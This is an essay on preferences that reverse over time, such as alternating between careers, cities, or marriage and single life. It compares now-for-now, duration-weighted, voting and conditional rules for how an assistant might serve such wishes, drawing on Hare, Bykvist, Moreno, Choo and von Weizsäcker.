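# Oscillating and cyclically reversing preferences: how rules for combining a person's wishes over time handle them

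## Reversing wishes and four rules for serving them

A reversing preference is a preference between two options that switches to its opposite and back at least once. For example, someone leaves nursing for teaching, misses nursing and goes back, and two years later wants to teach again. Each change is called a swing. Philosophers discuss such preferences in the theory of prudence, which concerns what a person should do for the sake of her own life as a whole. Economists study them in work on changing tastes. They create a practical problem for anyone who acts for the person, whether a spouse, a doctor, a financial adviser or an AI system, all called assistants here. An assistant must decide which of her wishes to serve, and several rules that seem sensible lead it to do different things on the same day.

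In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) considers a person who wants our help now in resisting her own later wishes, and asks, "how do we decide which side we are on?" He describes people who behave as if two selves took turns in command, but does not commit himself on whether there really are two. The rules below use a simpler unit, the time-slice, which is the person during one stretch of time, treated as the holder of the wishes she has then. Some philosophers think a person is literally made up of such stages, and *Prudence and Perdurance* discusses whether that view can explain why one stage should care about the wellbeing of the next. The rules don't depend on the answer, because they use time-slices only to keep track of which wishes the person has at which time.

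### What counts as a reversal

Most changes of preference don't reverse. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) gives the example of a child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers tax accountancy. An assistant who follows a lasting change like this has to adjust only once. But the first swing of an oscillating preference looks exactly like a lasting change. The assistant can tell the difference only when the preference swings back, and may already have sold the person's house by then.

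In a list of choices, random inconsistency can look like a reversing preference. Someone who barely cares whether she drinks tea or coffee may order tea on Monday, coffee on Tuesday and tea on Wednesday without any change in her preferences. A reversing preference holds for a stretch, during which the person gives the same answer whenever she is asked. Distinguishing the two requires treating preferences as states of mind that cause choices, as Strohmaier and Messerli do. Many economists have instead used the word as shorthand for behaviour, so that a person strictly prefers one option to another only if she never picks the other when both are available. By that test, a woman who picks nursing one year and teaching the next, with both open to her each time, counts as indifferent between them, even though she has a definite preference each time. The economist can avoid this result only by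 starting a new record at every reversal.

She isn't being illogical either, because at any one moment she ranks the two jobs only one way. People do sometimes have circular preferences at a single moment, such as preferring Bowie to Britney, Britney to the Bee Gees and the Bee Gees to Bowie. But a circle requires at least three options, while a preference between just two can reverse over time.

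A taste for variety is harder to set apart. Schelling observed that people want different food at breakfast and at dinner, and that someone may be a warrior by day and a romantic at night without the two being "in a quarrel with each other". One way to tell is to ask the person, in each mood, whether they endorse the whole schedule. The holidaymaker who wants snow in winter and the sea in summer will endorse that plan in both January and July, whereas the nurse who now wants to teach rejects the plan she made last year. In Schelling's own example, a traveller who knows he will want to watch the late film normally asks for a hotel room with a television, but if he is at odds with his later self, he pays extra for a room without one.

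That traveller also illustrates the slide towards immediate reward, which has its own large literature. In the standard model that Callender (2022) describes, a rational person discounts the future at a constant rate, so if a sweet tomorrow is worth half a sweet today, a sweet in two days is worth a quarter. Such discounting never reverses a choice between two dated rewards. If each day's wait multiplies value by *d*, a reward of size *A* on day *m* and a reward of size *B* on day *n* stand in the ratio (*A*/*B*) × *d*^(*m*−*n*), which doesn't depend on today's date. The ranking flips only if the person discounts the near future more steeply than the distant future, and then it flips towards whichever reward is close. For example, she may want to skip dessert before dinner but want it once she is at the table. For any one dessert, her wish reverses only once. The nurse's swings don't depend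 on how close a reward is, since her wish to teach comes in her second year back on the wards, not when a chance to teach is near. Some habits, such as smoking, plausibly mix the two patterns.

### Hare's terms and the requirement of prudence

R. M. Hare (1919–2002), a British moral philosopher, held that acting rightly means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, counting everyone's impartially. He therefore had to say which of a person's preferences count, and in *Moral Thinking* (1981) he sorted them by when the person has the wish and when the thing she wishes for would happen.

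*Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's moral philosophy, explains the result with the example of a smoker. He wants to smoke a cigarette now, which is a now-for-now preference. After smoking it he wants no more, but he knows that in an hour he will want another. That future wish about what he does at that time is a then-for-then preference. He also wishes now that in an hour he would have the willpower to refuse, which is a now-for-then preference. He can hold this preference while being quite sure that his then-for-then preference will conflict with it.

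Hare's requirement of prudence is that we should always have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. Now-for-then preferences are overridden whenever they conflict with these. The smoker's present hope for will power is therefore given no weight against the craving he will have in an hour.

It is strange to call that requirement prudence, and Hare did not defend it very hard. He offered it as a simplifying assumption that let him put off Richard Brandt's question of whether a sadistic wish that lasts an angry hour counts only 1/720 as much as one that lasts a month. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarked that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. Hare said more than once that his theory could do without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes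 his belief that a full account would give weight to all preferences.

Persson made the objection that matters most for people who alternate. Suppose I foresee that I will later want something only because I will understand the facts less well than I do now. Giving way to that later wish seems, in Persson's words, "the very opposite of prudence". Hare could answer that a wish resting on confusion is irrational and so was never counted. *Logic Fact and representation* finds this answer too quick, because a wish that I would lose today if fully exposed to facts and logic might survive the same exposure in me next year. When preferences reverse, the objection also applies in both directions. The nurse thinks she had forgotten what the wards were like when she was a teacher, and when she returns to teaching she will think she had forgotten the classroom as a nurse. Whoever judges which phase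 is confused is usually in one of them. Schelling, discussing people who cannot get out of bed, admitted that he wrote only when awake, so the self that might prefer bed "goes unrepresented".

Hare's requirement is to maximise a sum, so it differs from the now-for-now rule, which borrows his term. Following each wish as it comes maximises the sum only if serving one month's wish does not affect any other month. If moving has drawbacks of its own, or if the person must pick a single option for the whole period, maximising the sum will sometimes mean frustrating this month's wish to serve the others.

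### The four rules

Suppose that in each month the person wants one of two options for that month.

Under the now-for-now rule, the assistant provides in each month whatever she wants in that month, regardless of her earlier or later wishes. The rule is attractive because only the slice that has to live through a month decides what happens in it. People usually treat their own futures this way. When Schelling decides in summer whether to book a ski holiday eight months ahead, he normally wants his winter preferences to control the decision. The rule is also easy to follow, because the assistant doesn't need to predict or remember her wishes.

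Under the duration-weighted rule, the assistant adds up the months in which she wants each option and provides the one with the larger total the whole time. The rule is based on temporal neutrality, which Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, defines as equal concern for all parts of a person's life. Brink finds the idea in Adam Smith, whose prudent man gives up present ease for greater ease later, and later in the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for whom "Hereafter as such" deserves neither less nor more regard than the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if a wish two people have for a day counts twice as much as a wish one person has for a day, it would be arbitrary to count a wish one person has for two days only once.

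Duration cannot be the whole story, though. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, insisted that how strongly a person wants something must count along with how long. Bricker's method is to let *u*ₜ(*x*) stand for the value that the person at time *t* sets on a life *x*, and to average over the life:

*U*(*x*) = (1/*L*) × Σₜ *u*ₜ(*x*)

where *L* is the length of the life. In comparing two lives, Bricker scores each by the wishes the person would have in it. The average matters when one option makes the life longer. Bricker's example is a man with incurable cancer who has always thought a final year of deterioration worthless. Say he values the 51-year life with that year at 100 and the 50-year life without it at 101, at every moment in either. Summing gives 5,100 against 5,050 and recommends the year he never wanted. Averaging gives 100 against 101. Where both options fill the same stretch of time,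 as they will below, sum and average agree. Either way the method assumes that one can compare the strength of a wish in March with the strength of a wish in June, and Bricker is open about this being an idealisation. (Richard Pettigrew's later proposal also takes an average, but with weights that the person can set differently for different selves.)

The conditional rule comes in two forms. In one, the assistant counts a wish only while its condition holds. Bricker imagines ordering a huge dinner and wanting dessert afterwards, not realising that he will be too full to want it. His wish for dessert was conditional on still wanting it, so nobody loses anything when it lapses. Bricker contrasts this with a writer who has lived for one masterpiece and who, dying with the manuscript finished, stops caring about fame. Asked in youth whether his altered later self should decide about publication,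 the writer would have answered "definitely not!", so his earlier wish still counts.

The other form, from Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007), has the assistant judge each life by the person's attitude to it while she is leading it, and ignore how she would have felt about it from outside. On this view, a life goes well or badly for the person living it, and longing for a life one doesn't have is poor evidence of how it would go. Bykvist, who lays out these attitudes in a grid of possible lives, also limits the lapsing-wish idea by noting that personal ideals do not lapse. Someone may want to be honest and healthy even in a future in which she has become dishonest and lazy and no longer minds.

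Under the voting rule, each time-slice gets one vote, because each is equally the person, and the assistant follows the majority. A vote records only which option the slice prefers, so the rule doesn't require comparing the strength of a March wish with that of a June wish, which is the step Bricker had to assume. An obvious worry is that the outvoted slices are sacrificed to the others. Brink describes the traditional reply that sacrifice within a life, unlike sacrifice between people, is compensated, because the person who gives something up is the one who later benefits. This reply depends on the benefits coming later, so it is weaker for the final slice of a life.

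### Ten months of S and T

Let S and T be two cities, and let the person want them as follows.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish | S | S | S | T | T | S | S | S | T | T |

She starts in S, or in T if the rule requires it, at no cost. In each phase she wants her current favourite for the whole period, not just for that month, so her changing wishes don't reflect a taste for variety.

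An assistant following the now-for-now rule moves her three times, at the end of months 3, 5 and 8, so she is always where she wants to be.

A rule that counts only duration keeps her in S, because she wants S for six months and T for four. If her wishes for T are twice as strong, weighting duration by strength gives T a score of 8 and S a score of 6, so she lives in T instead. The cities tie when her wishes for T are 1.5 times as strong, so an assistant that misjudges strength by a modest amount can settle her in the wrong city for all ten months.

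The voting result depends on where one cuts the slices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests dividing people into slices within which the relevant preferences are stable. Here that gives four slices, one per phase, and a 2–2 tie. Cutting the year into months instead gives a 6–4 vote for S, which is the same as the duration count. Neither cut gives extra weight to the slice that is acting. In month 10 the monthly vote still keeps her in S because of wishes she no longer has, an effect the Encyclopedia calls curious.

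If the conditional rule makes each wish conditional on her still having it, every swing cancels the previous wish, and the assistant behaves exactly as under the now-for-now rule. Bykvist's form of the rule also requires information that isn't in the calendar, namely how she feels about S while living in S and about T while living in T. Suppose two women have this same calendar. One would rate life in S at 7 while living it and life in T at 3, and simply gets wistful about T every few months. The other would rate them at 2 and 6. The rule selects S for the first woman and T for the second. Bykvist deliberately avoids a complication by assuming that a person's attitude to her life stays constant throughout it. An alternator's rating of S may sink each time she longs for T. The assistant then has to combine her ratings over time before it can compare S with T, which raises the question of duration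 again.

### Scoring the rules

We can compare the rules by the number of switches, the time the person spends against her current wish, and her total loss from switching, whether in money, time, health or trust. We list switches and losses separately because some switches cause greater losses than others. For example, an employer who takes someone back once may not do it a second time. For the calendar, assume that every switch causes the same loss *c*.

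| Rule | What the assistant does | Switches | Months against current wish | Total switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now-for-now | Follows every swing | 3 | 0 | 3*c* |
| Duration alone | S throughout | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Duration × strength (T doubled) | T throughout | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Voting, one ballot per phase | No result | – | – | – |
| Conditional, by attitude while living it | S or T, depending on her ratings | 0 | 4 or 6 | 0 |

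Time against the current wish counts months without weighting them by the strength of the wish, so settling in T looks worse in the table than settling in S, even where the stronger wishes favour T.

The assistant is flip-flopping when it switches repeatedly and the person loses more from the switching than she gains. Here *c* is the burden of one move, measured in months of having one's current wish met, with all wishes equally strong. Following every swing spares her the four months of frustration she would have had in S but imposes a burden of 3*c*, so it becomes flip-flopping once *c* passes 4/3, or about forty days of satisfaction per move. Staying in S until month 8 and then moving to T for good involves one move and two frustrated months, for a total loss of *c* + 2. This plan is better than both following every swing and staying in S throughout when *c* is between 1 and 2. None of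 the four rules as stated recommends it, but Hare's requirement would if one counts the burden of moving as lost satisfaction.

Thomas Nagel made a broader version of this complaint against any theory on which a person's reasons come only from the desires she has when acting. According to *Prudence and the reasons of rational persons* (2001), he objects that such a person may have reason to start bringing about the very thing she foresees having reason to prevent. The paper replies that a rational agent's desires would evolve rationally and never require actions at cross purposes. That may be true of people whose desires settle. But a woman who signs a year's lease in S in month 3, knowing that she will probably wish for T soon, is close to Nagel's case, and calling her irrational does not help her assistant decide what to do about the lease.

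All these scores assume that the assistant can see the whole calendar in advance, which it usually can't. Suppose instead that it keeps a running count of duration and strength, with T-wishes doubled, acts on the count at the start of each month, and makes no move when the count is tied. T overtakes S only at the end of month 5, just as she goes back to wanting S. The assistant moves her to T for months 6 and 7 and returns her to S for months 8 to 10. She moves twice and spends six of the ten months in the city she doesn't currently want. The rule was stable when applied to the whole calendar, but here it acts like a delayed version of the now-for-now rule, making each move after the wish behind it has ended.

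Foresight alone doesn't solve this. Bricker mentions a future-directed kind of prudence that ignores past preferences. An assistant might adopt it and, at each swing, count only the months still to come, all at equal strength. At the start of month 4, the remaining months favour T by four to three. At the start of month 6 they favour S by three to two, and at month 9 only T-months are left. The assistant therefore switches three times, just as it would if it followed every wish. Duration-weighting stays steady in this calendar only if the assistant counts the past or refuses to reopen a plan once made, and a person in the middle of a T-phase may well ask why either should bind her.

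The opposite failure is paralysis, which occurs when a rule gives no direction, as in a tied vote, or prescribes doing nothing although every time-slice wants something done. If the rule keeps a running tally with one ballot per phase, the vote is tied after the second and fourth phases, each time she comes round to T. An assistant that then leaves things as they are has in effect chosen S, because she started there. Some other ways of breaking ties are better. The harm from doing nothing is clearer if she has been staying in a hotel while she decides. Every month she wants to leave it for either S or T, and a tied vote keeps her there.

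## Marriage: wanting to be single when married and married when single

In the calendar of S and T, the woman's wishes changed on fixed dates, wherever the assistant had put her. With marriage, the choice itself may cause the reversal. Bykvist describes someone who is considering marriage and knows she will prefer whichever status she lacks. If she marries, she will become a perfectionist about marriage and decide that hers falls short. If she stays single, she will keep more relaxed standards and wish she were married. Her wishes are anti-adaptive, meaning they shift against the situation she is in.

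This case creates a problem for the now-for-now rule that the calendar case didn't, because there following every wish at least kept her where she wanted to be. Here each move gives her a reason to want the opposite move, so an assistant that follows her wishes keeps paying for weddings and divorces without ever getting her where she wants to be.

### The grid of attitudes

Bykvist sets out her attitudes in a grid. Each row is the life from which she judges, and each column is the life she judges. A positive number means that she favours the life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent. Bykvist labels the lives only w1 and w2. If w1 is married life, the grid for this kind of case reads:

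| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Judging while married | −2 | 0 |
| Judging while single | 8 | 6 |

The rows show that she prefers single life while married (0 against −2) and married life while single (8 against 6). If an assistant asks which life she prefers, she will always name the one she is not living.

Favouring a life is different from preferring it to another. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they feel nothing in particular about not having one. In the same way, the married woman prefers single life without favouring it, because she only wants to get out of her marriage. The single woman likes her life quite a lot but thinks she would like marriage more.

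Bykvist's solution is to compare only the numbers on the diagonal, which give her attitude to each life while she is leading it. Married life gets −2 and single life gets 6, so single life is better for her. Bykvist ignores the 0 and the 8 because they give her attitude to a life she isn't leading. This is the second form of the conditional rule, and it gives an answer even though each self wants the other's life.

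In this case the answer depends only on the signs, because she would dislike one life and like the other. If the diagonal entries were 3 and 6, the assistant would have to compare the strength of her liking in one life with its strength in the other. Bykvist thinks this comparison is no stranger than saying that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, and suggests measuring each liking by how far it lies above something she is indifferent to.

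### The contradiction with Dominance

Ignoring the view from outside means giving up a principle that looks almost undeniable. Under this principle, which Bykvist calls Dominance, if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, it is the better life for her. Dominance conflicts with another natural principle, that a life is good for someone if and only if she favours it while leading it. Swapping the two numbers in the top row gives an example of the conflict.

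| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Judging while married | 0 | −2 |
| Judging while single | 8 | 6 |

Her preference no longer reverses, because she wants to be married whether she is married or single.

1. While married she is indifferent to married life (0), so it isn't good for her.
2. While single she favours single life (6), so it is good for her.
3. A life that isn't good for her can't leave her better off than one that is, so married life is not better for her than single life.
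4. She prefers married life whichever life she leads (0 against −2, and 8 against 6), so by Dominance it is better for her than single life.
5. Married life is therefore both better and not better for her than single life.

No step in the argument compares strength of feeling across the two lives, so doubting such comparisons doesn't avoid the need to reject one of the principles. An economist might keep Dominance and stop calling lives good or bad in themselves, only better or worse than each other. Bykvist answers with a grid in which a person rates both lives at −20 when living the first and both at 20 when living the second. She has no preference between them in either life, so someone who looks only at preferences has to call them equally good, although she would detest the first and love the second.

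Dominance also runs into difficulty without any help from the other principle. Add a third life, in which she lives with a partner unmarried, and let her rank the three like this:

| Life she is leading | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Married | Cohabiting, married, single |
| Single | Married, single, cohabiting |
| Cohabiting | Single, cohabiting, married |

Each self's ranking is consistent. But her married and single selves both prefer marriage to single life, her single and cohabiting selves both prefer single life to cohabiting, and her cohabiting and married selves both prefer cohabiting to marriage. Dominance therefore ranks the three lives in a cycle, each better than the next. A majority vote among the three selves produces the same cycle, by two to one each time.

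Other ways of keeping the outside view do little better. Suppose the assistant adds up both selves' ratings of each life. In the first grid, married life gets −2 + 8 and single life gets 0 + 6, so they tie at 6. The lives rated −20 and 20 also tie, at zero, which is hard to believe when she would hate one and love the other. Or suppose the assistant defers to whatever she actually prefers. Bykvist notes that in this dilemma, whichever life she chooses, her actual preference makes the other one better for her.

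### Wishes that lapse and ideals that don't

A simpler approach might be to tell the single woman that she wouldn't favour marriage once she was married. She may then see no point in marrying. Bykvist agrees that this works for a wish that is conditional on its own persistence, like the diner's wish for dessert. He guesses that many people now think of marriage in this way.

In the first grid, her wish to marry fails the test because she would stop favouring marriage once she was married. Her wish to be single again passes because she would favour single life once she was back in it. Both selves then point to single life, and the alternation stops. This requires the assistant to apply the test before it acts, not just drop each wish after she has lost it. For some people, the test leaves no wish to follow. If someone rates each status at 5 from outside and −2 from inside, both wishes fail,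 and her diagonal is tied as well.

Now suppose that she wants to marry because her religion teaches that marriage is sacred. She believes it is sacred whether or not she goes on caring about it, so she still wants to marry after learning that she will stop caring. Her wish was never conditional on her continuing to care, so the assistant can't object that a condition is unmet. It can still compare −2 with 6 and conclude that single life would go better for her, but she may accept that conclusion and want to marry anyway.

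In Bykvist's own story, the married self has ideals too. She is unhappy because she has come to hold an exacting ideal of marriage that her single self doesn't share. Knowing all the facts might not make the two selves agree, since what a well-informed person wants still depends on the kind of person she has become. The conditional rule therefore settles their conflict only where the wishes lapse. Where the wishes express ideals, the rule ranks the lives by how well they go for her but doesn't resolve the disagreement about marriage.

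Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, argues that even an unconditional wish brings no benefit if it has gone by the time it comes true. His example is Gary, who at twenty-one longs to live in Japan, loses all interest in his late twenties, and at thirty has to go there for two years because his company requires it. Intuitively the posting does nothing for Gary's wellbeing. Choo backs this up with two principles: a person benefits at a time only if she has the relevant wish then, and only once everything the benefit requires has happened. Apply them to a woman whose wish to be married dies soon after the wedding. She didn't benefit while single, because she wasn't yet married, and once the wish has died she has nothing left to satisfy. (Choo allows that some wishes are unconditional, such as his own wish to care for his wife when he is old, whether or not he will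 want to then.)

Choo admits that not everyone shares the intuition about Gary. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, describes a writer who finishes his great work and falls into a coma just before its publication. Bykvist thinks the publication makes the writer's life go better as a whole, though it doesn't improve any particular part of it. Choo looks for a time at which the person benefits, so the argument is weaker against someone who thinks that some benefits belong to a whole life. If Choo is right, the case for ignoring the single woman's 8 is stronger. But a religious woman who wants to marry may not be seeking a benefit.

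### McKerlie's comments

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, had already used the marriage example to ask what a prudent person ought to do. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, accepts the broad answer that when a choice will create one of two possible future selves with conflicting preferences, prudence favours the self with the higher wellbeing. But McKerlie questions how to measure that wellbeing. In a Dominance case, the married self would hate his life, while the unmarried self would love his and would love being married even more. McKerlie says Bykvist finds it obvious that the man should stay unmarried, and suspects this is because Bykvist gives comparative preferences no weight at all against attitudes to one life considered on its own.

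Bykvist attributes to McKerlie two ways of giving the outside view some weight. One is to deduct points from a life when the person leading it prefers another. In the first grid this changes nothing, because each self prefers the other life by two points and the deductions cancel. In the Dominance grid only the single woman prefers the other life, also by two points. Marriage would come out ahead only if each of those points weighed more than three times as much as a point of favouring.

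The other suggestion, a more serious challenge, is that favouring a life one isn't leading is a frustrated favouring and makes one's own life worse. The single woman favours marriage at 8. Subtracting the full 8 from her 6 leaves −2, which equals married life in the first grid and is below it in the Dominance grid. Bykvist replies that the absence of a good is not itself a bad. Otherwise, a woman who likes many lives and leads her favourite would be made worse off by each of the others.

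McKerlie also argued that regret should count, using the example of someone who is content with her career but deeply regrets never having written the book that would have expressed her best ideas. According to Bykvist, the grid already includes regret because its numbers are attitudes to a life as a whole. If single life comes with evenings of longing, the 6 is her rating of single life with those evenings included, and subtracting the longing again would count it twice. That seems right, provided the assistant asks her to rate the life as a whole. If it asks her on a good day whether she enjoys living alone, her rating will leave out the longing.

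Bykvist commented on McKerlie in turn. In *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's 'Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time'* (2007), he conceded some difficulties with his own earlier theory about past preferences, but not with the marriage grid.

### Marrying and divorcing repeatedly

In the original example she is either married or single for life, but someone who marries, divorces and marries again spends time in both states. In the 2022 paper Bykvist applies the diagonal to periods within one life, so that a period is good for her to the extent that she favours it during that period. With the attitudes of the first grid, four periods of equal length (married, single, married, single) score −2, 6, −2 and 6. Her longing for marriage while single does not raise the score of the marriage that follows.

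To compare whole plans, the assistant has to combine the scores. Adding them gives 24 for staying single throughout, 8 for alternating and −8 for staying married throughout, before allowing for the cost of weddings and divorces. On these numbers, alternating is better for the woman than staying married but much worse than never marrying.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that the diagonal doesn't answer any question we have reason to ask. In her example, someone keeps a watch and a ring all her life. In youth she rates the watch at 10 and the ring at −5, and in old age −3 and 7. We can ask how well off she is in youth with both objects, by adding along the row for youth, or how good the watch is for her over her whole life, by adding down the column for the watch. A period of life is both an object of her attitudes and a time at which she has them, so asking which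 period is better conflates the two questions.

For one married period and one single period in the same life, adding along the rows gives −2 for the time she is married and 14 for the time she is single, so she is far better off single. Adding down the columns gives 6 for each period, so the two are equally good for her. On Moreno's view, both conclusions are true.

Moreno also explains why the diagonal looks right to so many people. A young woman who loves grapes may expect to dislike them when she is old. If she gives a high rating to eating grapes in old age, she probably means that she would enjoy some now. She doesn't care what her older self eats. When each self is happy to let the other make her own choices, only the diagonal matters. But if the young woman does mind what happens later, Moreno thinks it is arbitrary to ignore that when judging how well off she is.

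Moreno is objecting to the 2022 paper, and her objection applies less to the original choice between two lives, where the marriage the single woman imagines never takes place. It does apply to the woman who marries again, because the assistant needs to know what her 8 refers to. It might reflect her attitude to the marriage that is actually coming, quarrels included, or only how nice it would be to have a husband this evening.

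Nobody seems to have published a reply to Moreno, but the 2022 paper contains part of one. Bykvist does count attitudes to other times, but as attitudes towards the life as a whole. He points out that people want things to happen in a certain order, and that he himself would prefer an intimate relationship that starts badly and ends well to one that starts well and ends badly. He leaves open how much such attitudes weigh, but suggests that it may depend on how long the person held them, how they arose, how closely connected she is to her other self, and how worthwhile their objects are. He also notes that if a memory pleases her now and she likes feeling pleased, the diagonal can count that as an attitude to her present life.

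On Moreno's view, rows and columns always add up to the same lifetime total, the sum of every number in the grid. We can therefore check whether the dispute affects the choice between the three plans.

| Plan over four periods | Diagonal only | All attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Married throughout | −8 | −32 |
| Alternating | 8 | 48 |
| Single throughout | 24 | 96 |

The ranking is the same whether we count every attitude or only those on the diagonal. If every attitude counts, alternating would beat staying single only if her longing for marriage were much stronger, so that while single she rated it above 20, compared with the 6 she gives to single life. Stronger longing would not change the ranking if only the diagonal counts.

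### When her feelings change within a marriage

All of this assumes, as Bykvist does, that she feels the same about a life for as long as she leads it. He adds in a note that without this assumption, a life may be good even if she doesn't favour it at every moment, so long as the favoured stretches make up for the others. The 2022 paper requires steady feelings only within each period, but it also requires the periods to be equally long, and Bykvist doesn't say where one period should end and the next begin.

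Suppose she rates marriage at 7 in its first year, 1 in its second and −5 in every later year, and rates single life at 6 in the first year of each spell and 3 in later years. Six years of marriage then average −2, the number in the original grid, but two years average 4. If she starts out single and the assistant adds up her yearly scores over six years, it gets −12 for marrying and staying married, 21 for staying single and 39 for marrying and divorcing in alternate years. Alternating takes six moves, so it beats staying single as long as each move lowers the total by less than three points. The conditional rule can therefore recommend alternation when her feelings fade during each spell and revive in the next, although it ruled alternation out when her feelings were steady.

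Whether the rule recommends this depends on how the feelings are added up, which the rule doesn't specify. Someone who gave more weight to the later years of a marriage, or scored each marriage as one long period, would get a different result from the same feelings. When Bykvist remarks that favoured stretches make up for others, he doesn't say how much favour is needed to offset a given amount of disfavour.

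The assistant can sometimes avoid the adding by treating the alternating life as a third life with its own place on the diagonal. It asks her, while she is leading a life of repeated marriage and divorce, how she feels about that life as a whole. If she steadily finds it exhausting, or steadily finds it more interesting than the alternatives, that rating can go straight into the comparison. But her attitude to the alternating life may alternate too, if she sees her past as a long search every time she falls in love and as a waste of years every time she divorces. The conditional rule then gives no answer, and the assistant has to use something outside the rule, such as how long she holds each view.

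### What the assistant does at each swing

If her feelings are steady, as in the first grid, and she is married and wants to leave, the conditional rule has the assistant help her divorce once it has checked that the −2 reflects the marriage and not a bad month. When she is single and wants to marry again, the assistant advises her to stay single. By then it has seen her both married and single, so it doesn't need to guess either number. The grid predicted that she would want to marry again, so that wish is not new evidence. A reason to think she would feel differently in the next marriage would count as new evidence.

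The first wedding is harder to handle. In the example she knows how she will feel, but a real assistant has only a forecast that contradicts what she confidently expects. It can tell her the forecast and ask whether she would still want to marry if it were correct.

For comparison, suppose the other rules use a running record of her wishes, count every year equally, and leave her status unchanged when the count is tied. Her wish reverses as soon as her status changes.

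| Rule | Married, wants to be single | Single, wants to be married | Result if she starts married |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now-for-now | Divorce | Marry | Endless switching |
| Duration-weighted | Divorce once years of wanting to be single lead | Marry once years of wanting to be married lead | Divorce after one year, then a switch every two years |
| Voting, one ballot per phase | Divorce | Tied vote, no move | Deadlock, with her single |
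| Conditional, by attitude while living it | Divorce | Stay single | One divorce |

The duration count never settles, because time spent in either status adds to the count for leaving it. The vote does settle, but it settles on the right status only by accident. If she starts single, her first phase produces a vote for marriage and her second produces a vote for being single. The votes tie, so she stays in a marriage she rates at −2.

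If she wants to remarry because she believes marriage is sacred, the assistant can still tell her that it expects her to be less happy married than single. But the conditional rule gives it no grounds to treat her wish as lapsed or to decide for her how much happiness the ideal is worth.

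## Consumption: losing the taste for whatever one has

The woman in Bykvist's marriage example changes her mind because her standards change. A person's preferences may also reverse simply because having something for a while lowers her taste for it and raises her taste for the alternative, even if prices, her income and her options stay the same. Economists began studying such changes in taste because they pose a problem for the usual way of judging a policy, which treats people's preferences as a fixed measure of how well off they are.

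### Adaptive and anti-adaptive preferences

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) calls any bundle of goods a basket, and assumes that a person who keeps one basket long enough ends up with the preferences that basket induces. Her preferences are adaptive if, for every pair of baskets *x* and *y*, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* while used to *x*, she still prefers *y* to *x* when she is used to *y*. The same must hold for liking *y* at least as much as *x*. His example is someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris, and who prefers Paris even more once she has settled there. Fixed preferences also count as adaptive, because they don't depend on which basket she is used to.

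When preferences are anti-adaptive, like those of the woman who wants to be single when married, a person likes a basket of goods less, compared with others, once she is used to it (von Weizsäcker 2005, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*).

He defines an improvement sequence as a series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the preferences that the earlier basket induced. If the sequence never returns to its first basket, he calls it an improvement path. An assistant that follows the now-for-now rule, and lets her tastes settle between changes, takes her along an improvement sequence. If such a sequence can return to its first basket, then following the rule can bring her back to where she began.

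There is a short argument that a person with adaptive preferences can't return to a basket *x* through a series of moves she prefers. Suppose we can measure satisfaction, and that she is never happier with a basket than when she is used to it. Moving from *x* to a basket she prefers raises her satisfaction, and getting used to the new basket doesn't lower it. Her satisfaction therefore rises with every step, so no series of steps can end at *x* again. If her preferences are anti-adaptive, getting used to the new basket can remove all the satisfaction she gained by moving, so a series of such moves can return her to *x*.

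Von Weizsäcker's theorems reach the same result without measuring satisfaction. Theorem 1 states that if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence returns to its start, provided three conditions hold:

- Continuity: a small change in the baskets or in her tastes doesn't overturn a strict preference.
- Non-satiation: she always prefers more of everything.
- Regularity: with two goods, if we draw the indifference curves of two different tastes through the same basket, they either coincide or meet only there. With more goods, she must also be able to replace any detour between two baskets with a step through some mixture of the two.

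Theorem 2 is a converse. Suppose no improvement sequence returns to its start, continuity and non-satiation hold, and what she buys in the long run at given prices doesn't depend on her initial tastes. Then her preferences are adaptive, and there is a fixed function *V* such that an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y* exactly when *V*(*y*) > *V*(*x*). In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) combines the two theorems into an "if and only if" statement. These versions of the theorems assume that tastes catch up with consumption after one period. For tastes that adjust continuously, his proof of Theorem 1 also needs the assumption that satisfaction with an unchanging basket never falls as she gets used to it.

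He shows why the conditions matter with three baskets. When used to A, a person ranks them B, A, C. When used to B, she ranks them C, B, A, and when used to C, she ranks them A, C, B. Every pair passes the test for adaptiveness, yet she moves from A to B to C and back to A, approving each step. Jobs and towns are separate options like these, so a person with adaptive preferences over three careers could still cycle through them. With only two options, adaptiveness rules out a cycle without the need for a theorem, because to return to *x* she would have to prefer *y* when used to *x* and *x* when used to *y*.

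### A move to the country and back

Suppose a woman in the city would pay up to €6,000 to live in the country, and a move costs €4,000. She moves, and by her own reckoning is €2,000 better off. A year later she would pay €6,000 to be back in the city, so she moves again. She now lives where she started and has €8,000 less. An assistant following the now-for-now rule would have arranged both moves without acting against her wishes. At one move a year, she will spend €40,000 in a decade, and she will stop only when she has so little money left that a move is no longer worth €4,000 to her.

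Von Weizsäcker tells the same story about a piano. The owner sells it for €500, then misses it and buys a similar one for €700, which leaves him €200 poorer. If somebody now gives him €200, he is exactly where he began, although he considered every step a gain when he took it.

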